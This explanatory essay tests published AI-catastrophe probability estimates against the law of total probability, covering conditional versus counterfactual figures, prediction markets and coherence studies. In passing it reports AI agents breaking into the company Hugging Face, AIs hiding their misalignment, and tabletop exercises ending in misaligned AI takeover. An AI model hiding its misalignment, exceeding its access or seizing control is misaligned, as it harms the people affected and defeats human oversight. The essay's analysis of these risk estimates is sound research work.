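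If someone brought about a slowdown in both the hard and the easy worlds, the risk would be 30%, the average of 10% and 50%. If someone prevented a slowdown in both, the risk would be 40%, the average of 70% and 10%. But she expects a slowdown only in the hard worlds, which makes the risk 10% in both kinds of world, so her overall probability is 10%.

Her overall probability of 10% would fail the range test if the test were applied to 30% and 40%, because it is 20 points below the lower figure, too far for rounding to explain. Yet she is coherent, because her conditional probabilities are both 10%, and so is their average. A hospital that operated on all its patients, or on none, would lose more of them than one that operated only on those who needed it. Her 30% and 40% are like the death rates under the first two policies, and her 10% is like the death rate under the third. If she expected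 governments to make the wrong choice every time, slowing down only in easy worlds, her overall probability would be 60%, above both counterfactual figures.

This can't happen to someone who thinks that a slowdown never raises the risk in any kind of world. To prove it, sort the possible worlds into kinds, finely enough that within one kind the occurrence of a slowdown is no further evidence about the risk. Let kind k have probability qₖ. In worlds of that kind, let sₖ be the chance of a slowdown, aₖ the risk with one and bₖ the risk without one. Then, summing over all kinds,

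P(C) = Σ qₖ × [sₖaₖ + (1 − sₖ)bₖ]

Each bracket is a weighted average of aₖ and bₖ. If a slowdown never raises the risk, aₖ is at most bₖ, so the bracket is at least aₖ and at most bₖ. Multiplying by qₖ and adding up the kinds gives

Σ qₖaₖ ≤ P(C) ≤ Σ qₖbₖ

The left sum is the risk if someone brought about a slowdown everywhere, and the right sum is the risk if someone prevented one everywhere. The overall probability must lie between them. If a slowdown never *lowers* the risk, the same proof works with the inequalities reversed.

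If a person's overall probability falls outside her counterfactual range, she should say whether a slowdown would backfire in any kind of world, and whether it would help in any. If she rules out either, her figures are inconsistent. The proof doesn't justify the weighted-average test, which the first forecaster failed even though he thinks a slowdown always helps.

### What "if" means

Grammar might help tell the two kinds of estimate apart. Philosophers distinguish indicative conditionals from subjunctive ones, also called counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives a pair of examples from Ernest Adams. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is easy to accept, because somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a claim about what would have happened without Oswald, and one can reject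 it while accepting the first.

The difference in grammar is less help with sentences about the future. In the encyclopedia's example, you warn somebody, "If you go in you will get hurt." He stays outside and the roof collapses, so you tell him that he would have got hurt if he had gone in. You seem to be repeating your warning, with "would" in place of "will". Some philosophers therefore group "will" sentences about the future with the subjunctives. Jonathan Bennett did so in 1988 but had changed his mind by 1995. Hájek (2014) remarks that indicatives and counterfactuals seem to coincide in the future tense. A forecaster who says "if we slow down, the risk will be 26%" may therefore be using correct English and still be giving a counterfactual estimate.

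Frank Ramsey suggested that when two people argue over "if p, then q" and are unsure of p, they add p hypothetically to what they know and then work out how strongly to believe q. Adams made this precise by equating the probability of a simple "if" sentence with the conditional probability of its second part given its first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* gives the example of a fair die, for which "if it lands on an even number, it lands on six" has a probability of 1/3. In standard logic, the sentence would mean "either it isn't even or it's a six", which has a probability of 2/3. On that reading, the first forecaster would have to give "if there is a slowdown, there is a catastrophe" a probability of 80%, of which 65 points come from futures with no slowdown.

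Robert Stalnaker gave "if" sentences a different meaning. On his account, "if A, then C" is true exactly when C is true in the possible world most like the actual one among those where A is true. The sentence is then a claim like any other and has its own probability. In 1970 Stalnaker proposed that this probability always equals the conditional probability of C given A.

David Lewis showed in 1976 that the proposal leads to absurd results. His proof uses the law of total probability. Write S → C for "if there is a slowdown, there is a catastrophe", and divide the possibilities by whether there is a catastrophe:

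P(S → C) = P(S → C | C) × P(C) + P(S → C | not-C) × P(not-C)

Suppose that the probability of S → C equals the conditional probability of C given S, and that this still holds after one learns whether C is true. Then P(S → C | C) equals P(C | S and C), which is 1 because C is given. Likewise, P(S → C | not-C) equals P(C | S and not-C), which is 0. Weighting these two values by the probabilities of C and not-C gives P(S → C) = P(C). The probability of catastrophe given a slowdown would therefore have to equal the overall probability. A slowdown could then never be evidence for or against catastrophe, and the first forecaster, with 43% and 38%, would be irrational.

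Philosophers still dispute what this proves. Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, argues that such "triviality results" don't refute Adams, because they rely on an implausibly strong view of what makes a constraint on credences a requirement of rationality. Subjunctives have a similar problem. According to Leitgeb (2012), one can arrive at a degree of belief in a counterfactual either by supposing its first part or by judging how likely the sentence is to be true, and a further triviality result shows that the two can't always match. The ratio P(C and S) / P(S) is unaffected, since computing it doesn't require deciding what "if" means. But it is risky to ask people how likely it is to be *true* that a slowdown would end in catastrophe.

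Lewis also worked out how to calculate the probability of Stalnaker's "if" sentences, by a procedure he called imaging. The encyclopedia explains it with 100 straws, of which 90 are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. Someone draws one, and you want the probability that if it is longer than 10 cm, it is shorter than 15 cm. To get the conditional probability, you discard the 90 short straws. One of the remaining ten is shorter than 15 cm, so the answer is 10%. In imaging, you instead move the probability of each short straw to the most similar straw longer than 10 cm, which is the 11 cm one. That straw now has a probability of 91%, so the answer is 91%.

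The forecaster's two figures for a slowdown differ in the same way. He gets 43% by discarding the 650 futures without a slowdown. To get 26%, he keeps those futures but imagines adding a slowdown to each, without changing how hard alignment is.

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, applied this distinction to choices. On their theory, as Dorst explains in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, a person should weigh each outcome of an act by the probability that it *would* result if she performed the act, instead of its probability given that she performs it. The theory assumes that there is always a fact about which outcome would result. According to *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Lewis and Brian Skyrms later assumed only that there is a fact about what the *chance* of each outcome would be. This weaker assumption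 fits the forecaster better, since he thinks a slowdown in a hard world would leave a 50% chance of catastrophe.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(C | do(S)) for the probability of C if someone intervenes to bring about S. In the forecaster's case,

P(C | S) = 86% × 50% + 14% × 2% = 43%

P(C | do(S)) = 50% × 50% + 50% × 2% = 26%

Both lines use the same risks, 50% if alignment is hard and 2% if it is easy. In the first, he weights them by how likely each kind of world is once he has learned of a slowdown. In the second, he weights them by his current probabilities, because he would learn nothing about alignment from a forced slowdown.

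### Do conditional prediction markets reveal effects?

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed making decisions with betting markets, a system he calls futarchy. Traders make called-off bets on an outcome in two markets, one for each option, and the decision-maker picks the option with the better price.

In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight objected in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that such prices estimate P(A | B), while a decision needs P(A | do(B)). People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself helps only a little. Likewise, if the American president declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, traders would raise their estimate of the risk of nuclear war, partly because of the no-fly zone itself and partly because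 a president willing to declare one might do other dangerous things. The earliest general statement of the objection that Dynomight knows of is a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*.

If traders held the first forecaster's views, a $1 ticket on catastrophe would cost 43 cents in the market that assumes a slowdown and 35 cents in the market that assumes no slowdown. A government that based its decision on these prices would reject a slowdown, even though slowing down would cut the risk by 24 percentage points.

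Letting the market make the decision doesn't always help. In one of Dynomight's examples, traders bet on whether each of two coins will land heads, and the organiser flips only the one with the higher price. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Coin A is the better choice, but a ticket on coin B is worth more because traders may learn how B lands before the market closes. If it always lands heads, its price rises, the organiser flips it and the ticket pays. If it always lands tails, the organiser flips A and refunds the ticket on B. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and announced a day before the close which way coin B would land. Before the announcement, traders bid B far above A.

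Dynomight also offers a proof that changing the payouts can't fix this. Two traders might agree about everything that will happen if the bets stand, and disagree only about what would have happened in the cases where the organiser cancels them. A ticket's payout in those cases can't depend on what would have happened, so both traders would pay the same price under any payout rule, even though their overall beliefs differ.

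In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the price of coin B would be far above 59 cents and that relying on it would be a mistake. He attributes the problem to the order of events, in which traders set a price, new information comes out, and then somebody uses it to decide. He would therefore let people with inside information trade, and announce each decision just before making it. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a market before each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he maintains that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision depends on information that the prices don't reflect, and that serious distortions are rare.

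The slowdown example supports his diagnosis. If traders knew that alignment was hard, the two prices would be 50 and 90 cents. If they knew it was easy, the prices would be 2 and 10 cents. A slowdown would look better in both cases. But his remedy seems unlikely to work for this decision, because governments would probably act on secret reports about AI systems that traders had never seen.

The other remedy is to randomise the decision. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes that the organiser cancel all bets 99.9% of the time and otherwise choose at random, so that the choice isn't evidence about anything else. According to a related result in *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't always do best by reporting honestly when the decision-maker takes the option that looks best, but adding some randomness to the rule can make honesty their best strategy. Commenters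 on the first proposal objected that traders would have little reason to study a question that matters one time in a thousand. Its author replied that the organiser could multiply the reward by a thousand on those occasions and insure against the cost. A more basic problem for AI is that the decision-makers have to agree to randomise, and the United States and China won't choose a slowdown that way. One commenter gave the example of a lawsuit. He wanted to know his chances if Apple sued him, but he can't make Apple decide by lottery whether to sue.

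But the conditional prices are the right ones for checking an overall probability, even when they are a bad guide to action. In the coin example, B always lands heads in the cases where the organiser flips it and always tails in the others. The figures satisfy the law of total probability: 59% × 100% + 41% × 0% = 59%.

### Wordings that elicit the right figure

The table gives five ways to ask about a slowdown and the answers that the first forecaster would probably give.

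| Question | Answer | Use in the check |
|---|---|---|
| If governments slowed AI development, how likely would a catastrophe be? | 26% | None in the weighted-average test |
| If governments slow AI development, how likely is a catastrophe? | 26% or 43% | Unclear until he explains what he meant |
| Suppose you learn only that governments will agree to a slowdown, not why. How likely is a catastrophe now? | 43% | Conditional probability |
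| What is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a catastrophe, with a refund if there is no slowdown? | 43 cents | Conditional probability, if he ignores the trouble of collecting |
| Out of 1,000 futures, how many have a slowdown, and how many of those end in catastrophe? | 350 and 151 | Conditional probability and scenario weight |

The words "not why" in the third question matter because someone who pictures a particular cause, such as a terrible accident, will give the probability of catastrophe given a slowdown *and* an accident. It helps to ask first what might cause a slowdown and how likely each cause is. The case without a slowdown needs the same wording, because the absence of a slowdown is also evidence.

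The last question is the safest because a person counting futures with a slowdown has to think about which futures those are, and is less likely to just add a slowdown to the present world. This question also gives the weight, which the other questions leave out.

Other scenarios need the same care. "If AGI arrived before 2030" might mean the present world with faster progress, but actual early arrival would also be evidence about which methods had worked. Readers of a published figure, such as Kokotajlo's 15% for a world that follows Plan A, may have no way to find out which question the speaker was answering. If the speaker is available, one can ask him how likely a catastrophe would be if someone forced a slowdown on the world as it is, and then how likely he would think it if he learned that governments were going to agree to one. If he gives the same number twice, he should be willing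 to say that news of a slowdown would tell him nothing about the danger beyond the effect of the slowdown itself.

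## Do published estimates pass?

Most well-known estimates pass, often because the person giving the estimate left out the number that would make the test strict. Readers can usually still work out what that number would have to be and ask whether the person could believe it.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and Plan A

In his interview with 80,000 Hours on 27 and 28 July 2026, Kokotajlo gave both figures for Plan A: a 5–20% chance that it or something like it happens, and a risk of about 15% if it does. The 5–20% is the spread of guesses among the several people who wrote the plan, and it doesn't measure how uncertain any one of them is. He said people's answers differed on the 15% too.

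On 3 August, Kokotajlo recorded a podcast for Lawfare, which covers law and national security. The host said that Kokotajlo had first given Plan A a probability of 15%, then raised it to 18% after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July. The host said he had also lowered Plan D, in which companies race ahead without restraint, from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo did not dispute these figures. They fit the AI Futures Project's description of Plan A as a recommendation and not a prediction, though "plausible enough to aim for".

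News reports since 2024 have put Kokotajlo's overall probability of catastrophe at 70%. He gave no overall figure on the podcast, and the 70% is about two years older than his figures for Plan A, so he may no longer hold it. If he does, the table shows what it would require, assuming the 15% risk, at both ends of the authors' range and at his own two weights.

| Weight on Plan A | Risk without Plan A, if the overall figure is 70% | Highest possible overall figure |
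|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73% | 96% |
| 15% | 80% | 87% |
| 18% | 82% | 85% |
| 20% | 84% | 83% |

In the third row, for example, Plan A contributes 18% × 15% = 2.7 points. The other 67.3 points have to come from the 82% of futures without Plan A, so the probability of catastrophe in those futures must be 67.3 / 82, or about 82%. The last column gives the ceiling on the overall probability, which depends only on the figures for Plan A. His overall probability of 70% is below the ceiling in every row, so he passes. Someone who accepted his 18% and 15% but gave an overall probability of 90% would fail.

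He may believe that the risk without Plan A is about 80%, but his remarks would also fit a risk of 55%. He told 80,000 Hours that AIs were more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions, and that his all-things-considered view was that people would not solve the problems in time. On the podcast he called losing control the most likely result of a race. With a weight of 18% on Plan A, any risk above 50% in the other futures would fit these remarks, so the overall probability could be anywhere from about 44% to 85%.

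His words and the 15% may also refer to different outcomes. A world war or a permanent dictatorship might count as a total catastrophe even if AIs never turned on people. If so, his estimate of the risk without Plan A should be higher than his probability that people lose control.

"Without Plan A" is also a broader scenario than "under current conditions". Kokotajlo's team describes four alternatives to Plan A. Plan D is an unrestrained race. In Plan C, the United States slows down by a few months while keeping its lead over China. In Plan B, it also tries to hold China back, for example by sabotage. In Plan S, governments shut AI development down. Kokotajlo said on the podcast that there were more options than these five plans, such as the United States regulating its own companies and hoping that China followed.

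His weights for Plans A and D therefore leave 62% for all other futures. If Plan D were certain to end in catastrophe, it would contribute 20 percentage points to the overall probability, and Plan A would contribute 2.7. An overall probability of 70% would need another 47.3 points from the remaining 62%, so the average risk in those futures would have to be at least 76%. With his earlier weights of 15% for Plan A and 30% for Plan D, the same calculation gives at least 69%.

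This requirement is stricter than the 80% in the table, because it applies to futures in which somebody has tried to slow down. He might accept it for Plan C, since he thinks a few months are nowhere near enough to solve alignment. It is harder to accept for a shutdown, which he considers much more reasonable than Plans C and D. If Plan S had a weight of 10% and were as safe as Plan A, the remaining 52% would need an average risk of 88%, even with Plan D at 100%. He can hold all these views together only if he thinks half-measures barely help.

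If his overall figure was 70% when Plan A had a weight of 15%, his risk without Plan A was about 80%. Moving 3 points of weight to Plan A, where his risk is 15%, requires the overall figure to fall by about 2 points, to 68%.

The move away from Plan D could lower his overall probability further. Plan D lost 10 points, of which 3 went to Plan A and 7 to the remaining scenarios. If Plan D has a risk of 90%, his overall probability should fall by about 2 points if the 7 points went to futures as dangerous as Plan D, and by 7.5 points if they went to futures as safe as Plan A.

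All of this assumes that the risk in each scenario stayed the same. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the Hugging Face incident was a more egregious example of misalignment than he had expected by this time. He now thinks the alignment situation is a bit worse than he expected a year or two ago, and the governance situation better. If his estimate of the risk without Plan A rose from 80% to 82%, that would be enough to keep his overall figure at 70%. Other news might have changed only the weights. For example, he was encouraged by a petition in which about 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for governments to be able to slow AI development, which is evidence more about politics than about how hard alignment is.

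His 15% also applies to a narrower case than the weight of 5–20%. The 15% is for doing Plan A itself, while the weight covers Plan A "or something like it", and a similar agreement might be worse. His team has run about 100 exercises in which people play governments, companies and AIs. The players quite often agreed to shut AI development down, but usually only after a superintelligent AI had gone rogue, when it was too late.

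In about ten of the exercises, the organisers stipulated that the United States and China already wanted something like Plan A. These went much better on average, although roughly two ended with misaligned AIs taking over after a new American administration abandoned the limits. But stipulating an agreement gives only a counterfactual estimate, and a conditional estimate also has to cover agreements that governments reach in a panic.

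Suppose that a third of the futures with something like Plan A have a late agreement and a 60% risk, and the rest have the 15% risk. The risk given something like Plan A then doubles to 30%. With a weight of 18%, the ceiling rises from 85% to 87%, and an overall figure of 70% requires a 79% risk without Plan A instead of 82%. The ambiguity hardly affects the check because the scenario is unlikely.

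### Paul Christiano's takeover figures

In 2023 Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, published a list of his probabilities to clear up confusion about what he believed. Three of them were totals:

| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI systems that humans build; 7% by smarter systems that those systems build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of an AI takeover; 9% for other reasons |
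| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% by takeover; 24% in other ways |

"Powerful" here means powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. One reader, whose own figure was 80–90%, had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%. His p(doom) could be put near either number, depending on whether "doom" means a takeover or any irreversible failure.

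The totals agree with their parts because Christiano added up the parts to get them. But dividing the 11% by the 22% gives only a lower bound of 50% on his probability that most humans would die if there were a takeover. A commenter pointed out that the 11% is part of the 20%, which has a ten-year limit, while the 22% has no limit. A takeover could also kill most people after the ten years. If Christiano gave such late deaths a further 3%, the conditional probability would be 14/22, or about 64%.

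When asked about a related ambiguity, Christiano said that almost all of his takeover probability fell within the ten years, and that his views were not precise enough to draw the distinction. His answer makes the 50% a better approximation, but it could still be off, because AIs might take over in the ninth year and most deaths might follow in the twelfth.

In the discussion below the list, he wrote that he would perhaps give a 50% chance of takeover "with no policy effort whatsoever to avoid it", compared with his 22% with realistic efforts. The 22% is his overall probability, because he had said his estimates took account of the efforts he expected people to make. For the floor to stay at or below 22%, he can give futures without any effort a probability of at most 22/50, or 44%.

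He then corrected himself, saying that his probability of a takeover by AI systems that humans build was more like 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it, compared with 15% unconditionally. That lowers the maximum probability he can give to "no effort" to 15/50, or 30%. He could give it the full 30% only if he thought that any effort at all would remove the risk completely. If he gave "no effort" a 10% chance, the risk with some effort would be (15 − 5) / 90, or about 11%.

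Christiano's estimates pass easily, since hardly anyone expects the whole world to make no effort. The cap matters more to a reader who accepts his 50% for that scenario but is more cynical about governments and companies. If she gives "no effort" a 60% chance, her probability of a takeover by AI that humans build must be at least 30%, twice Christiano's.

But Christiano doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent counterfactual. He found it hard to separate voluntary measures from regulation, which he considered a serious ambiguity in the number. His first version excluded only policy, and he thought companies might still avoid a takeover because they wanted to make a good product, while his second version excluded every effort. He also said that if nobody ever made an effort, eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first.

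If he is right about this, "no effort" can't be one of the scenarios in a partition, because nobody could say which futures belong to it. His 22% would then be both his overall probability and his risk with realistic efforts, and the 50% would have no weight attached. A usable scenario would be recognisable afterwards, such as "no government limits the training of the most capable AI systems before 2035".

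The person he was answering had given a seemingly very different conditional probability, 95% or more, but later explained that he was using a different condition. He was supposing that whatever measures people tried turned out to be insufficient, given how large the danger really was. This comes close to supposing that a catastrophe happens, so a figure near 100% follows almost from the meaning of the words. He noted that changes in his overall probability therefore come entirely from his estimate of whether people will respond well enough, for which he had no firm number. A conditional figure of this kind can hardly fail the range test, and it is little evidence of how dangerous the technology is.

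Christiano also told readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". He might answer the same question with 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. In odds, these are about 1 to 1, 2 to 1 and 1 to 2, so his odds can double or halve. Halving or doubling the odds for his 22% gives a range of 12% to 36%.

If his figures varied independently, he might say 36% overall and 33% for no effort on the same day, which would put the implied cap above 100%. It's more likely that a gloomy day raises both. If the odds of both double, the cap on the weight of "no policy effort" is 36/67, or 54%. If they both halve, it is 12/33, or 37%. The 44% is a reasonable summary of what he believed, but a weight a few points higher wouldn't show a contradiction.

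### Toby Ord's one in six

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity had about a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes within a hundred years. In an interview the same year, he stressed that this estimate did not assume business as usual. He put the risk at about one in three if people carried on mostly ignoring the dangers, and he thought a really serious effort could remove nearly all of it.

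Given Ord's estimate of one in three for business as usual, the weight on that scenario can be at most one half. It would be exactly one half if a serious effort reduced the risk to zero and there were no scenarios in between. If the risk with an effort were 5%, the weight would be (16.7 − 5) / (33.3 − 5), or about 41%. Ord could accept either number, since he said there was a good chance that people would rise to the challenge.

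His book also gives one in ten for AI alone. Checking that figure would require his estimate of the risk from AI if people ignored that risk. The one in three can't be used instead, because it includes engineered pandemics, nuclear war and everything else.

### Multiplied chains

Some other estimates, like the survival-story one, multiply a series of conditional probabilities. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six steps that would all have to happen for a catastrophe and estimated the chance of each, given the earlier ones. He gave a 65% chance that advanced AI systems able to plan and act strategically would be possible and affordable by 2070, an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build them, and a 40% chance that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use. He then gave a 65% chance that some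 systems would seek power in harmful, high-impact ways, a 40% chance that this would permanently disempower humanity, and a 95% chance that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%.

The chain sorts all futures by the point at which they leave it:

| Where the chain ends | Share of futures |
|---|---|
| The systems are not feasible by 2070 | 35% |
| Feasible, but no strong incentive to build them | 13% |
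| Strong incentive, but aligned systems are not much harder to build | 31.2% |
| Much harder, but no high-impact failures | 7.3% |
| Failures, but no permanent disempowerment | 8.1% |
| Disempowerment, but no existential catastrophe | 0.3% |
| All six steps happen | 5.1% |

The overall probability is 5.1% if the risk in each of the first six rows is zero, and higher if any of those risks is above zero.

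Some of the zeros follow from the definitions. People can't lose control before 2070 to systems that nobody can build before 2070, and if humanity is never disempowered, there has been no catastrophe of the kind Carlsmith was estimating. The zero in the third row is harder to justify. Even if aligned systems are not much harder to build, a careless or hurried company might still build misaligned ones. A 10% risk in that row would add 3.1 percentage points and bring the total to about 8%.

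The zeros also depend on which catastrophes and what period the estimate covers. An estimate that covered every AI catastrophe, including those in which people misuse obedient systems, would need an argument for each zero in the first five rows. An estimate without a deadline would need a figure for the 35% of futures in which the systems arrive after 2070 or never.

Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% in 2022, about twice the product of the probabilities he gave the six steps in 2021. If the new total still means that all six steps happen, their probabilities must have changed too. For example, raising the third from 40% to 60% and the fifth from 40% to 52% gives almost exactly 10%. If the probabilities had stayed the same, the additional 5 points would have to come from futures in which at least one step doesn't happen, and the total would no longer measure the probability that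 all six do.

A longer chain of reassuring estimates produces a lower number. The blogger whose 2.6% came up earlier gives a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent agents. He thinks there is a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them, and a 30% chance that further work then fails as well. If both fail, there is a 40% chance that people don't respond to near-misses in time, and finally an 80% chance that the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone:

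90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80% = 2.6%

Most of his probability, 63% (90% × 70%), is in the branch where someone builds superintelligent agents and ordinary training aligns them. The risk of a catastrophe caused by *misaligned* AI in that branch is zero almost by definition. But if he allowed a 5% chance that the agents only appeared aligned, the branch would add 3.2 percentage points to his total, more than doubling it.

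The later steps are also hard to estimate, because each one assumes that all the earlier ones went badly. By the fourth step, two attempts at alignment have failed. Kokotajlo's worry about AIs that hide their misalignment is most relevant in those futures, since hidden failures produce fewer near-misses. If the chance that people respond in time were 30% in those futures instead of 60%, the product would be 4.5%. Someone who answered the fourth question while picturing an average future would make the total too low, and checking the multiplication would not reveal the error.

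### Averaging over possible worlds

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered prizes for arguments that changed its estimates of the risk from AI. One entrant, aiming to account for uncertainty more fully than a single chain does, collected survey answers on a chain of steps much like Carlsmith's and used them to build a distribution of forecasts. He concluded that there was a 33.2% chance that the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI is below 1%, and a 7.6% chance that it is above 35%. His headline estimate of the risk was 1.6%.

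These figures can't all be one person's credences. The most dangerous worlds alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35%, or about 2.7%, to the overall probability. Another 59.2% of worlds have risks between 1% and 35%, so they add at least 0.6 points, which brings the minimum to about 3.3%. The overall probability can be at most 33.2% × 1% + 59.2% × 35% + 7.6% × 100%, or about 29%.

The 1.6% is too low because it is a geometric mean rather than a weighted average. A geometric mean multiplies numbers together and takes a root, whereas an ordinary (arithmetic) mean adds them up and divides. An ordinary average of the author's distribution gives 9.65%. According to a commenter who objected to the method, this was in line with what the fund already believed, roughly 3% before 2043 and 9% before 2100. The entry therefore disagreed with the fund only because it used a geometric mean.

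The objector's first example was a fair coin that decides which of two trick coins you flip next. One lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. The probability of heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of 99% and 1% is about 10%. The geometric mean for tails is also about 10%, so the two means don't add up to 100%.

The author replied that he had used the geometric mean of the *odds* and converted the result back to a probability. This gives the right answer for the coins, because odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 cancel out, but it doesn't work in general. In another of the objector's examples, your chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Out of 200 such bets, 100 of each kind, you would expect to win 1 + 49 = 50, so your overall chance is 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. If the bet pays $80 when you win and costs $20 when you lose, it is worth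 $5 on average, but someone who trusted the 9% would turn it down.

The method also breaks the rule that every partition must give the same total. An example is drawing balls from a series of urns, with a 10% chance overall that the final ball is dangerous. The objector listed three ways to split this chance into two stages, although he was making a different point, about when it is worth acting to reduce a risk. The last column shows the result of applying the contest entry's method to each.

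| First stage | Ordinary weighted average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of a 9.9% risk, 50% chance of a 10.1% risk | 10% | 10% |
| 50% chance of a 19% risk, 50% chance of a 1% risk | 10% | 4.6% |
| 10% chance of a 99.1% risk, 90% chance of a 0.1% risk | 10% | 0.3% |

The chance of drawing a dangerous ball is the same in each row, and only the order in which you learn things differs. With the geometric mean, a person could lower her p(doom) from 10% to 0.3% by describing her uncertainty differently. For small risks like these, the more she thinks the danger depends on facts she doesn't know, the lower the risk will appear.

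The author had a partial defence. Forecasters sometimes use the geometric mean of odds to combine several people's estimates of the same thing, and there are theoretical and practical arguments for it as a default. Another commenter agreed that the author's data were closer to a survey than to objective probabilities of different worlds. On this reading, the 7.6% is a share of the combined forecasts and nobody needs to have a 7.6% credence in a very dangerous world, so the law of total probability would not apply to it. But the author would also have to drop his conclusion about which worlds we are likely to live in, because it treats those shares as credences.

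The author conceded that he was not sure there was a principled reason to prefer either average for his purpose. He cared much more about the distribution and thought the fund should focus less on single numbers. He said that acting on an average was sometimes like buying trousers with 1.97 legs. The objector agreed that distributions matter and that comparing two actions sometimes requires more than a single probability. He suggested pooling the experts' answers to each question with the geometric mean, then taking an ordinary average over the remaining uncertainty. The second step is the weighted-average test. Someone who follows this procedure can still reach a low overall figure, but only by giving less weight to the dangerous worlds or by thinking them less dangerous.

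## How often do people and AI forecasters fail when tested?

Few published p(doom) figures come with all the numbers that a strict test needs, but researchers can ask for those numbers in an experiment. Psychologists have done this with people, and computer scientists now do it with language models. People's average estimates can come close to the law of total probability even when individual answers don't, but their choices have violated it by 10 percentage points. The most coherent language models tested in October 2026 missed by about 2 percentage points on small puzzles. None of these experiments used AI catastrophe as the outcome.

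### Noise in people's estimates

People often break the rules of probability. In the conjunction fallacy, for example, they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. The usual explanation is that people rely on rules of thumb. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose instead that people follow probability theory but make random errors.

In their model, a person estimates the chance of rain by recalling a sample of days and counting the wet ones. Now and then she misreads a memory and counts a dry day as wet, or a wet one as dry. If this happens with probability d, and the true share of wet days is p, then

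average estimate = (1 − d) × p + d × (1 − p) = (1 − 2d) × p + d

Noise pulls every estimate towards 50%, so with d at 10%, a probability of 5% becomes 14% on average, and one of 38% becomes about 40%.

The noise cancels in some combinations of estimates. P(A) + P(B) should equal P(A and B) + P(A or B). Each of the four estimates contains one extra d, so there are two on each side and the sides are still equal on average. P(A) should also equal P(A and B) + P(A and not-B), but here one side has one extra d and the other has two, so the parts add up to more than the estimate of P(A) on average. Costello and Watts analysed data from two experiments and found that people's judgments were very close to probability theory where the noise should cancel, and deviated systematically where it shouldn't.

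Predicting what noise does to the law of total probability requires a model of conditional estimates, which Costello and Watts added in 2016. To estimate the chance of a late train given rain, a person takes the days she reads as wet and counts how many of those she reads as having a late train. Suppose the invented forecaster treats possible futures in this way and misreads 10% of the time:

| | Without noise | Average with noise |
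|---|---|---|
| Researchers solve alignment in time | 40% | 42% |
| Risk if they do | 5% | 20% |
| Risk if they don't | 60% | 55% |
| Overall probability | 38% | 40% |

The noisy figures still agree, since 42% × 20% + 58% × 55% is about 40%. This holds for any pair of scenarios, because every day she reads as late is one she also reads as either wet or dry. Noise has quadrupled one of her risks, so figures that pass the weighted-average test can still be badly distorted.

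With three scenarios, the noise no longer cancels. If she estimates each weight separately, the weights add up to 110% on average, which raises the weighted average proportionally, from 40% to 44%. Rescaling the weights so that they add up to 100% removes the error. Asking for joint probabilities, such as "a slowdown *and* a catastrophe", works less well. Even with two scenarios, their sum would be 10 points too high.

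These predictions are about averages. One person who answers once can miss in either direction, and under the model, that doesn't mean she is incoherent in any deeper sense. If she answers again about a pair of scenarios and misses in the same direction, the miss needs another explanation.

In a rival theory, the Bayesian sampler, people also start from a small sample of remembered or imagined cases, but they deliberately adjust the result towards a prior guess because a few cases are weak evidence. Under both theories, estimates shift away from 0% and 100%, so the theories are hard to tell apart. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found human-like biases in four language models. The models' answers didn't clearly distinguish between the theories, though Zhu and Griffiths thought the Bayesian sampler fitted them better.

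### Choices that break the law

James Townsend and colleagues designed an experiment in which people looked at pictures of faces and decided whether to attack or withdraw. In some trials they first said whether the face belonged to a "good" or a "bad" person, and in others they only chose an action. Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2009 with 26 participants. Narrow faces usually belonged to the bad group and wide faces to the good group.

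| | Narrow faces | Wide faces |
|---|---|---|
| Called the face "good" | 17% | 84% |
| Attacked after saying "good" | 41% | 35% |
| Attacked after saying "bad" | 63% | 52% |
| Weighted average | 59% | 38% |
| Attacked when not asked for a category | 69% | 39% |

The law holds almost exactly for wide faces but fails by 10 points for narrow faces. The 69% for narrow faces even fails the range test, because it is above both 41% and 63%. *A Quantum Probability Approach to Improving Human–AI Decision Making* reports similar violations when a computer supplied the category, and in an online experiment where people analysed images with an AI assistant.

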